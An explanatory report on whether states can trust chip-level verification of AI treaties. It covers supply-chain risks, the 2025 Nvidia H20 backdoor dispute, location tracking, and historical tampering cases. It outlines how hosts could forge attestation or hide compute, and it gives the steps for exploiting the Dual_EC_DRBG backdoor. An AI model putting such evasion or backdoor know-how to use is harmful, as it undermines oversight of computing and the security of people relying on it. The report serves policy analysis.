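# Trusting verification hardware between states that distrust its manufacturers

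## What does a state have to trust when it relies on a verification chip?

Verification hardware is equipment that produces evidence about how other computers operate. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed it as a way for states to check each other's compliance with agreements on artificial intelligence. A government may be willing to limit how it trains or deploys powerful AI systems only if its rivals do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that such agreements may depend on verification, because a state that restrains itself alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. Chips are convenient to check because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones for months, they come from very few factories, and inspectors can count them. The host is the state whose data centres and chips are examined, and the inspector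 is the state or international body that examines them. (The AI literature uses "prover" and "verifier".) In a treaty between the United States and China, each would be both.

Besides counting chips, the inspector needs some trace of what they computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He compares this to uranium centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run and how they are configured. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one form the rule itself could take, in which the parties set a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which a violation becomes possible, and verify all computing power above it.

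In Shavit's scheme, each chip would copy the part of the AI model in its memory at random moments and store a short mathematical fingerprint of that copy. The host would later have to produce a training record that accounts for the fingerprint. Inspectors would examine only a random sample of chips. For a world stock of ten million chips and a training run of about 10^25 operations, Shavit estimates some 232,000 chip inspections a year, which would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The scheme needs so few inspectors because the chips keep the logs. If someone has made the chips keep false logs without leaving a mark on them, the inspectors will not detect it.

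### The parts behind a signed report

A verification module is a chip, part of a chip, or attached device that produces such evidence. The evidence depends on a few components that most modern chips already have in some form.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device. The vendor usually writes it and signs it, which means attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. In secure boot, the chip checks this signature at start-up and runs only firmware with an approved one. The secret keys and the checking circuit sit in a small area called the root of trust, and every other security claim about the chip depends on it. In attestation, the chip uses the same keys to sign and send out a statement of its identity and the software it is running, so an inspector in another country can tell which firmware is active. In *Verification for International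 AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect remote attestation to give robust results, provided that nobody has violated the root of trust. That is a large assumption, especially because, as Baker and colleagues note, the hardware vendor decides which firmware counts as approved in typical systems.

The host also physically possesses the chip. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally understand unlimited physical access to be enough to undermine attestation and signed firmware. Most such attacks damage the chip, however, so tamper-evidence helps. Interference with a tamper-evident device leaves traces that an inspection can find, even if nothing prevented it.

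A backdoor is a deliberately hidden way to control a device, extract data from it or make it report falsely. Tamper-evidence does not reveal a backdoor that was in the design from the start, because nobody has interfered with the chip.

### Who handles a chip before it reaches the data centre

When Nvidia designs an AI chip to be made in Taiwan, its engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language, but they do not write the whole description. Chip companies license ready-made circuit blocks for standard jobs, such as exchanging data with memory, from firms like Arm in Britain or Synopsys in the United States. Design software then turns the description into a physical layout of billions of transistors. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software. The layout is far too complex to check by hand. Baker and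 colleagues cite an Amazon figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design.

The layout goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC makes the masks, the stencils that carry the pattern of each layer, and prints the layers onto silicon wafers with lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply. TSMC or a subcontractor then cuts the wafer into dies and packages each one with stacks of memory, mostly from South Korean suppliers. Nvidia writes and signs the firmware. Server makers mount the chips on boards, shippers move them, and the data centre operator then has physical possession of them for years.

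Each party that handles a chip during design and production has an opportunity to tamper with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), drawing on a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, lists malicious licensed blocks added during design; hardware trojans (malicious changes to the circuit) made at the factory by altering the chemical doping of the silicon; and the substitution of one die for another during packaging. No software update can repair any of these once the chip is in use. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, but cutting and packaging happen at many more sites and are harder to monitor, so he wants a documented chain of custody for wafers and dies.

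A Chinese-designed chip, such as one from Huawei's Ascend line, involves a different set of companies. Huawei designs the chip and writes and signs its firmware. SMIC, a manufacturer in mainland China, fabricates it. Huawei builds servers around the chips, and Chinese companies run them. Foreign involvement comes near the beginning of the process. American export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC and from new American design tools, but Chinese factories still print chips with imported lithography machines, including ASML's. Huawei discloses little about whose circuit blocks, design software and masks it uses, so outsiders know less about those steps than about the same steps for Nvidia's chips.

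No single government has authority over the whole supply chain behind the Nvidia chip, because American law covers the designer and most of the design software, while Taiwanese law covers the factory. China has authority over nearly everything from design onward for the Huawei chip, and it is also the host when the chip is in a Chinese data centre.

### Two opposite fears

The inspector fears false reports. Shavit raises the possibility that the chipmaker and the host collude on firmware with a backdoor that switches off the logging. A host with a stolen copy of a chip's secret key could also sign invented reports on another machine while the chip does something else. Baker and colleagues add that the designer could understate the chip's speed. An inspector relies on the designer's data sheet when comparing the work a host declares with the work its chips could have done. If the chips are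 really 30 percent faster than the data sheet states, the host can leave the extra work out of its declaration and the two totals will still match.

The host fears that the other side could use the verification module to copy secrets, locate military computers, or shut down the data centre in a crisis. Published proposals openly include some of these functions. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let the treaty's Executive Council remotely disable chips whose compliance it cannot verify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that could restrict a chip to certain places and block it from operating if it misses a regular firmware update, for instance one every three months. As safeguards, the design would be fully open source, a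 quorum of states could hold the power to change the rules, and nobody could trigger the self-destruct response remotely. The module would still be able to stop the chip, which could be a way to enforce a treaty or a weapon, depending on who can operate it.

The fears also differ in how many doctored chips they involve, so random inspection addresses the inspector's fear better than the host's. A host that wants to hide a large training run has to doctor a great many chips, and random inspection has a fair chance of finding one. Spying on the host may take only one doctored chip. Harack and colleagues point out that a single modified device inside a protected group of chips could expose large amounts of unencrypted data, and they conclude that inspecting finished hardware cannot feasibly guard against this.

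### Why the designer's nationality matters

Suppose the United States is the inspector and China is the host. The data centre is in China in both cases, and only the origin of the chips changes.

| Chips in a Chinese data centre | What Washington would fear | What Beijing would fear |
|---|---|---|
| US-designed, made in Taiwan | The operator opens up or hacks the chips, extracts keys and forges reports. | The designer has built in, or could later add by firmware update, a way to spy, track or shut down. |
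| Chinese-designed, made in China | Designer, manufacturer and operator cooperate on false logs, copied keys or misstated speeds. | Little from the designer; some risk from foreign tools and circuit blocks, and from whatever the inspector brings in. |

The designer picks the circuit blocks, knows the layout better than anyone and normally signs the firmware. It also answers to the courts and security services of its home state. If that state is either the inspector or the host, the designer's privileged position threatens the other party. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged risks of the kind a host would face.

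Even when the chip is American, Washington still has to worry in the upper row, though about break-ins rather than collusion. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the confidential computing feature of its Hopper chips, which hides data and code even from the machine's operator, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Ordinary mistakes are also common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. But the designer in the lower row can leave a vulnerability in the chip deliberately, while an attacker in the upper row has to find one. The lower row is also less studied, because hardware security research more often assumes a dishonest manufacturer than a dishonest designer.

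Under a reciprocal treaty, Chinese inspectors in an American data centre full of Nvidia chips would face the collusion problem in full.

### On the chip or beside it

So far the verification module has been part of the AI chip. Engineers could instead build it as a separate device, which would change whom each state has to trust.

On-chip verification uses security features inside the AI chip, such as secure boot and attestation. It gives the closest view of the computation, and some of the features already exist in chips on sale. But the inspector has to rely on the chip it wants to check. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can image a finished advanced chip, with its tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, without destroying it. Mistakes are also expensive to fix. In an illustration by Baker and colleagues, replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000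 each would cost $120 billion.

Off-chip verification attaches separate equipment to the data centre. Network taps record data passing between chips, and analog sensors measure quantities such as power draw. An inspector can compare the results with the work the host has declared. These devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so states could make them jointly or on older production lines, whose simpler products are easier to examine. States could also fit some of them to AI chips already in use. Off-chip verification is less precise, however, because the inspector has to infer the computation from outside the chip.

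Researchers disagree about how soon this hardware could be ready. Harack and colleagues think off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, while new on-chip features would take years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They say that a tap that catches all traffic between AI chips would require redesigning the hardware around them, and that tight margins of error might require one device per chip, which means millions of devices. The longer estimate looks safer for a full system, especially since Harack and colleagues themselves leave open how difficult, costly and slow their network-based scheme would be at scale.

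The module that Petrie and colleagues propose falls between the two types. A separate "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and see everything that goes in or out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this arrangement as easier to harden physically but warns that it creates a single point of failure.

Separate devices would let Washington rely on a tap or sensor whose construction it had overseen, instead of on Huawei's root of trust. The same device could be a risk to Beijing. Baker and colleagues accept that, without strong precautions, a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Beijing would have little to fear from the designer of a data centre's chips if they all came from Huawei, but the data centre would now have equipment on its internal network that a rival had helped to build.

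## Why did China summon Nvidia in 2025, and what was established?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip it sold in China. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied the allegation. The regulator also said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to reveal their location, which a public bill confirmed. The dispute concerned export controls, not a treaty, but it is a rare case of a government reacting publicly to verification features in a rival's chips.

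### American plans to locate exported chips

Nvidia developed the H20 for Chinese buyers after the US government restricted exports of more capable AI chips in 2023. In April 2025 the US banned sales of the H20 to China as well, according to *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, a report by the Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW. Such bans are hard to enforce once a chip has left the United States. A company in Malaysia or Singapore can buy the chip legally and pass it on to China, and American officials may never find out.

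Supporters of the Chip Security Act wanted to close this gap. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. Republican Bill Huizenga introduced a matching House bill on 15 May, with Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The Senate bill would give exporters 180 days to add location verification to advanced chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone had tampered with it. Stronger "secondary" protections would follow later. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted that the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

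In July the Trump administration reversed the H20 ban, so Chinese companies could buy the chip again. Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by DW. In the same month the administration published an AI Action Plan, under which the Commerce Department and other agencies were to explore "new and existing location verification features" that could keep advanced chips out of hostile countries.

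On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, devices or software, then use them to switch on microphones or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

### The summons and Nvidia's reply

The regulator's statement ten days later was only a few sentences long. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, gives it in English. The regulator asserted that Nvidia's chips had recently been found to have serious security problems, and that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature". It told Nvidia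 to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20s sold in China, and to submit supporting materials.

The regulator did not name the experts, publish a test result, or identify a suspicious circuit, piece of firmware or transmission. Xinhua, the state news agency, relied on the same anonymous experts in its account, which China Daily published as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

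The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its legal basis. Geopolitechs traces the power to summon companies to Articles 56, 44 and 64 of those laws, respectively. Each article lets officials summon a company when they discover a significant security risk and require it to fix the problem. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the fines that might follow were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a small amount for a company of Nvidia's size.

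When the regulator summoned Nvidia, the company faced only the possibility of a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been much more serious than the summons. The regulator opened such a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

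An Nvidia spokesperson responded the same evening, telling the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Qian (2025) reported the denial the next day in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*.

Nvidia made a longer argument in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post was aimed at Washington at least as much as Beijing. Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack and would damage trust in American technology. He gave the example of the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting officials read them. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government's access put users off. Reber also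 rejected the comparison between kill switches and "find my phone" features. He wrote that phone owners control those features and can leave them off, whereas a hardwired switch would be like a car whose dealer kept a remote control for the parking brake.

### Tracking, shutdown and hidden access are separate claims

Part of the confusion came from translation. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted a version in which the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. In the Xinhua and Geopolitechs translations, the experts claimed only that the technologies had matured, which doesn't mean that Nvidia had put them into a particular chip. Schneier's headline also described both functions as backdoors, although neither needs to be secret.

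**Tracking.** In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that can indicate which country a chip is in, at least with the operator's cooperation. The software infers location from signal delays, not GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which draws on Reuters.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The signature stops another computer near the server from answering in the chip's place, unless someone has copied the chip's key.

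This does not show that any H20 sent its location to Nvidia in 2025. Nvidia said that customers choose whether to install the software, and denied that its chips contain tracking hardware. The version Nvidia later released can monitor Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports a further indication that tracking is feasible. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that "of course" the company could do what the Chip Security Act required. Foster said nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs,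 had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

The claim that Nvidia's chips can be shut down remotely has less public support. Wccftech quotes a December 2025 statement in which Nvidia said that neither it nor any remote actor could disable one of its chips. Nvidia's monitoring software only reads data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off chips, even if it showed that they had been smuggled to China. This limit on the software does not prove that the chips themselves lack a remote shutdown function.

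Researchers had published designs for chips that stop working without regular approval, including the module by Petrie and colleagues, but a published design is poor evidence that chips on sale work this way. Even if Nvidia is truthful about its current chips, it could add a restriction later because it signs their firmware.

The regulator used the word "backdoor" but did not say where in the H20 one might be, who could operate it or how anyone had found it. Americans were openly discussing the two functions it did describe. Neither the regulator's statements nor Nvidia's denial amounts to a technical examination, so the public evidence does not establish whether the H20 had a backdoor.

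### Competing explanations for the timing

Geopolitechs takes the security concern seriously and sees the American push for location verification as the regulator's key reason for acting and the main difference from earlier Chinese cases against US chip companies. Beijing's later guidance to Chinese companies also fits this reading. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), officials sent notices over several weeks discouraging purchases of the H20, especially for government and national security work. Spying or a sudden shutdown would do the most harm in that work.

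Beijing could also object to depending on American chips without suspecting spyware. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the government as wary of American control over its chip supply. Washington had just banned the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months, which was reason enough to be wary.

The case for a bargaining motive rests mostly on timing. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington reversed its ban on H20 sales to China. Threatening those sales could have helped China in the talks. But the timing also fits the security explanation, since the regulator had less reason to question new H20 shipments while Washington was blocking them.

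The other common explanation is that Beijing wanted to support Chinese chipmakers. The Ministry of State Security had recommended domestic chips in its July warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given Beijing another reason to prefer them by publicly describing the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the chip rose sharply in China after those remarks.

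Beijing's later decisions suggest that several of these motives were at work. In January 2026 it let three of China's largest technology companies buy the H200, a more capable Nvidia chip. Reuters, as cited by the Washington Examiner, described this as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against the development of its own. A government that believed every Nvidia chip contained a working kill switch would probably not have approved the purchases. More likely, Beijing saw some risk and thought commercial companies could bear it.

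### Sales, software and the bill by December 2026

The United States approved export licences for the H200 in December 2025, and by March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was reporting the first Chinese orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The end of H200 sales is weak evidence about Chinese security policy, because Washington was tightening its own rules at the same time.

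Attention had also moved from backdoors to smuggling. Eastland's article and the Reuters explainer that The Standard published as *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* both discuss Nvidia's position in China at length, but neither mentions any technical finding by the Chinese regulator about the H20.

When Nvidia announced its location software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, installation was optional, and the company promised to publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips.

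The new rule followed intense pressure over a US criminal investigation into alleged smuggling by Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore that says it complies with export law. Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the customer's servers to send data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer can use the results to prove compliance to American auditors. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that it is still neither a built-in GPS tracker nor a remote switch.

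The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. By November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

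On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the final defence package. Eastland reported the next day that Congress still had to pass the package, though it had passed one every year for half a century.

The Act now headed for a vote would be milder than the Chinese regulator's description of American plans. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Under an earlier version, companies could comply through site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026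 that signals were the cheapest of these methods.

The committee version also required the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, which the chip would have to verify before connecting, Infobae reports. If Congress passed it, an American authority could in effect stop a chip by withholding its licence. Beijing's regulator warned of this kind of power in 2025, when no American law required it.

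### Why disclosure and denial did not settle the matter

Chinese officials objected even to a location check that everyone knows about, which is not strictly a backdoor because nobody has hidden it. They warned Nvidia against tracking features as well as possible backdoors, according to a CNBC report carried by Vietnam Star. Nvidia uses the word just as loosely when it calls the Clipper Chip's built-in access for officials a backdoor, since the US government announced the chip publicly. In both cases the objection was that an outside party could use the feature without the owner's consent, and disclosing the feature does not change that.

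The designers of a verification module for an AI treaty should expect the same objection. But China had not agreed to the Chip Security Act and would gain nothing from it, since the Act was meant to keep China from getting the chips, whereas a treaty would give China a say over the module and a right to check American data centres in return. China would therefore probably resist a module it had helped to negotiate less strongly than the H20 affair suggests.

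But consent may not last if relations worsen after the devices are in place. Officials who wanted to leave the treaty could then quote its technical documents as evidence of foreign control, much as the regulator quoted American lawmakers and experts.

American assurances would not help much either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American group that supports the Act, says signal-based location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That may well be true of a properly built system, but Beijing would still have to trust the company that built it and the government that could change the rules. Washington does not extend that trust to Chinese network equipment.

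Nvidia's denial of 31 July has the same weakness, because the company would have issued it whether or not it had built a backdoor. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to build one, since it could lose customers all over the world if the backdoor were discovered. But it would have the same reason to deny a backdoor it had built, whether by choice or under a secret order.

The integrity check in Fleet Intelligence also cannot reassure a Chinese operator who suspects Nvidia. The software collects measurements from the chip, signed with keys that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's own service then compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced. A pass shows only that the chip is in the state Nvidia expects.

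## What grounds do states have for suspecting each other's hardware?

Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contained a backdoor, but Beijing could point to cases in which American agencies had tampered with equipment bound for other countries. Internal documents and official inquiries confirm a few tampering operations. Many more accusations come from officials who published no technical proof, and at least one famous story rests on anonymous sources whom every company involved has contradicted.

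### A cipher company with hidden owners

The best documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. Drawing on a 96-page internal CIA history and a German counterpart, Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, reported that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company from 1970. More than 120 countries bought its machines. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decoded came from those machines. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued it until 2018.

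The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, according to its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). The Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, also described the joint ownership as fact in its *Stellungnahme* (2021).

Much of the sabotage took place at the design stage. Electronic cipher machines of the period used shift registers, rows of bits that move one place at each step and produce a stream of apparently random digits. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes how Peter Jenks of the NSA devised a shift register whose output looked random but which the agency could break. The NSA then designed the cipher logic, and Crypto AG built it into products. The agencies also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different ideas of how to operate the machines securely.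 Most of the company's engineers did not know about the sabotage.

Swiss investigators had trouble uncovering the scheme even in Switzerland. After Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, the Swiss federal police investigated the company but gave up without establishing who owned it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the scheme since 1993 but did not tell the responsible ministers. It was collecting technical details of the weak machines so that it could read other countries' messages too.

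The GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because the authorities could inspect and even influence the designs. The GPDel concluded that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. But *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) recounts that another Swiss manufacturer had also sold insecure equipment to the federal government. The broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec, whose customers included the Swiss intelligence services.

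China and the Soviet Union never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it had ties to the West. Their suspicion protected them, although American analysts still learned about both countries by reading the messages of other governments that dealt with them. A Chinese official who refuses an American verification module today could reasonably cite this experience.

### Equipment opened on its way to the customer

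Intelligence agencies can also tamper with a product without the manufacturer's help. An NSA manager described how the agency did this in an internal article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), which Edward Snowden later leaked. The agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets and took them to a secret location. Staff there installed "beacon implants", repacked the devices and sent them on. One beacon connected back to the NSA several months later and gave the agency access to the customer's network.

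A photograph in the article shows staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping some equipment to fake addresses to make interception harder, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). Cisco denied weakening its products for any government, and nothing in the leaked article suggests that Cisco had helped. The company also pointed out in its *Customer Recommendations* that the article did not identify specific products or describe the implants. The leak therefore confirms the practice but does not let customers check whether their own router was affected.

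Other governments have used supply chains in similar ways. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* cites an internal American intelligence wiki's claim that Germany's BND had set up front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components. According to the same wiki, France's foreign intelligence service delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. That claim is weaker than the NSA's account of its own work, since it came from a source with only indirect access.

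In a more recent and lethal case, thousands of pagers that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had bought exploded in September 2024. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners before handing them out and had found nothing.

American officials have also reportedly tampered with AI hardware in transit, though for a more limited purpose. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, some in the packaging and some inside the servers. Such a tracker cannot read a server's data, but the report gave Beijing another reason to worry about what else might be inside an imported machine.

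### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which Nvidia cited in its argument against kill switches, was openly designed to give the government access to encrypted calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split into halves and store with two separate agencies. At the start of an encrypted call, the chip sent a block of data from which officials holding both halves could recover the key for that call. The cipher stayed classified until 1998.

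In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the chip checked this block with a code of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then be fully encrypted, and officials could not recover its key. The design also gave foreign buyers no protection from the US government, because both agencies holding the key halves were American.

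### A public constant that could hide a private key

In 2006, the US standards agency, NIST, published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Anyone who can predict the random numbers used in encryption can often work out the keys. The method's full specification was public, but it could still have contained a backdoor that only the designer could use.

The method relies on points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together to give further points. Adding *n* copies of a point *P* together gives the point *nP*. This is quick to compute, but on a large curve nobody knows a practical way to find *n* from *P* and *nP*.

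The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*. If x(*A*) stands for the horizontal coordinate of a point *A*, the generator repeats these steps:

1. It takes its secret internal number *s* and computes *r* = x(*sP*).
2. It computes x(*rQ*), removes the first 16 bits and outputs the rest as random data.
3. It replaces *s* with a new secret number, x(*rP*).

Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, a short presentation by two Microsoft researchers in 2007, pointed out that some number *e* must exist for which *P* = *eQ*. Whoever knows *e* can predict the generator:

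1. The attacker takes one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the point *rQ*.
2. The attacker multiplies that point by *e*. Since *e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*), the result is *rP*.
3. The horizontal coordinate of *rP* is the generator's next secret number, from which the attacker can compute all later output, as long as the generator adds no fresh randomness.

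The attacker has to do this for each candidate point and find the right one by comparing its predictions with the next few bits of real output. On the smallest curve in the standard, 32 bytes of output are enough, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, part of a website where cryptographers document the affair.

Outsiders cannot calculate *e* from the published points. But a designer could pick a secret number *d*, publish *Q* = *dP*, and then derive *e* from *d* with simple arithmetic. The standard did not explain where *Q* came from. Testing the generator would not reveal whether somebody knows *e*, because its output is the same either way.

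The 2013 Snowden reports made it seem much more likely that the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG contained a deliberate backdoor. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, note that the reports pointed to a systematic NSA effort to subvert standards. They add that the generator was much slower than its alternatives and its output was less random, so engineers had little reason to choose it on merit. The security company RSA had nevertheless made it the default in one of its products. In September 2013, Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* noted that RSA was now telling developers to avoid it. NIST later withdrew the generator.

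However, nobody has published *e*, and Project Bullrun says only that a deliberate attack is possible. Exploiting the weakness in real internet traffic is also harder than the basic attack suggests, because products reveal different amounts of the generator's output, and some mix in other data or contain bugs that hinder the attack.

A later incident at Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, showed that someone else can take over a backdoor. Juniper used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own value of *Q*. In December 2015 it disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in the firewall software. Checkoway and colleagues found in 2016 that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* in 2012. This would have let the intruder decrypt traffic that passed through the firewalls, if they knew the secret number matching the new *Q*. The change was small, so an inspector who had approved the earlier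 version would have seen almost the same program.

### Why unexplained constants are not proof

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, once looked just as suspicious. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA. Its security depended on eight tables of constants, the S-boxes, and neither organisation would fully explain how IBM had chosen them. Many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

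In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small differences between messages carry through to their encrypted versions. DES resisted it unusually well, and most changes to its tables weakened it. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack twenty years earlier and had chosen the tables to resist it. They had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because publishing their reasons would have revealed the attack.

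The NSA did weaken DES in another way, but that weakness, a short key, was public. According to a declassified agency history, the NSA pressed for a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention DES and Dual_EC as standards that the NSA may have weakened. The comparison holds for the length of the DES key but not for the S-boxes. Their remedy, which makes sense for both standards, is for states that distrust each other to justify every design choice in a verification module as they make it. IBM had a good explanation for its S-boxes, but outsiders waited almost two decades for it, and until then they could not tell whether the values were protective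 or malicious.

### American measures against Chinese equipment

American officials have suspected Huawei for well over a decade. According to *The Intercept*, the NSA feared in a secret briefing that Huawei could help Beijing tap a transatlantic cable carrying defence industry traffic, because the company had installed a router during an upgrade in 2008. The NSA broke into Huawei's corporate communications to look for links to the Chinese military. *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* revealed the operation but cited no evidence of such links.

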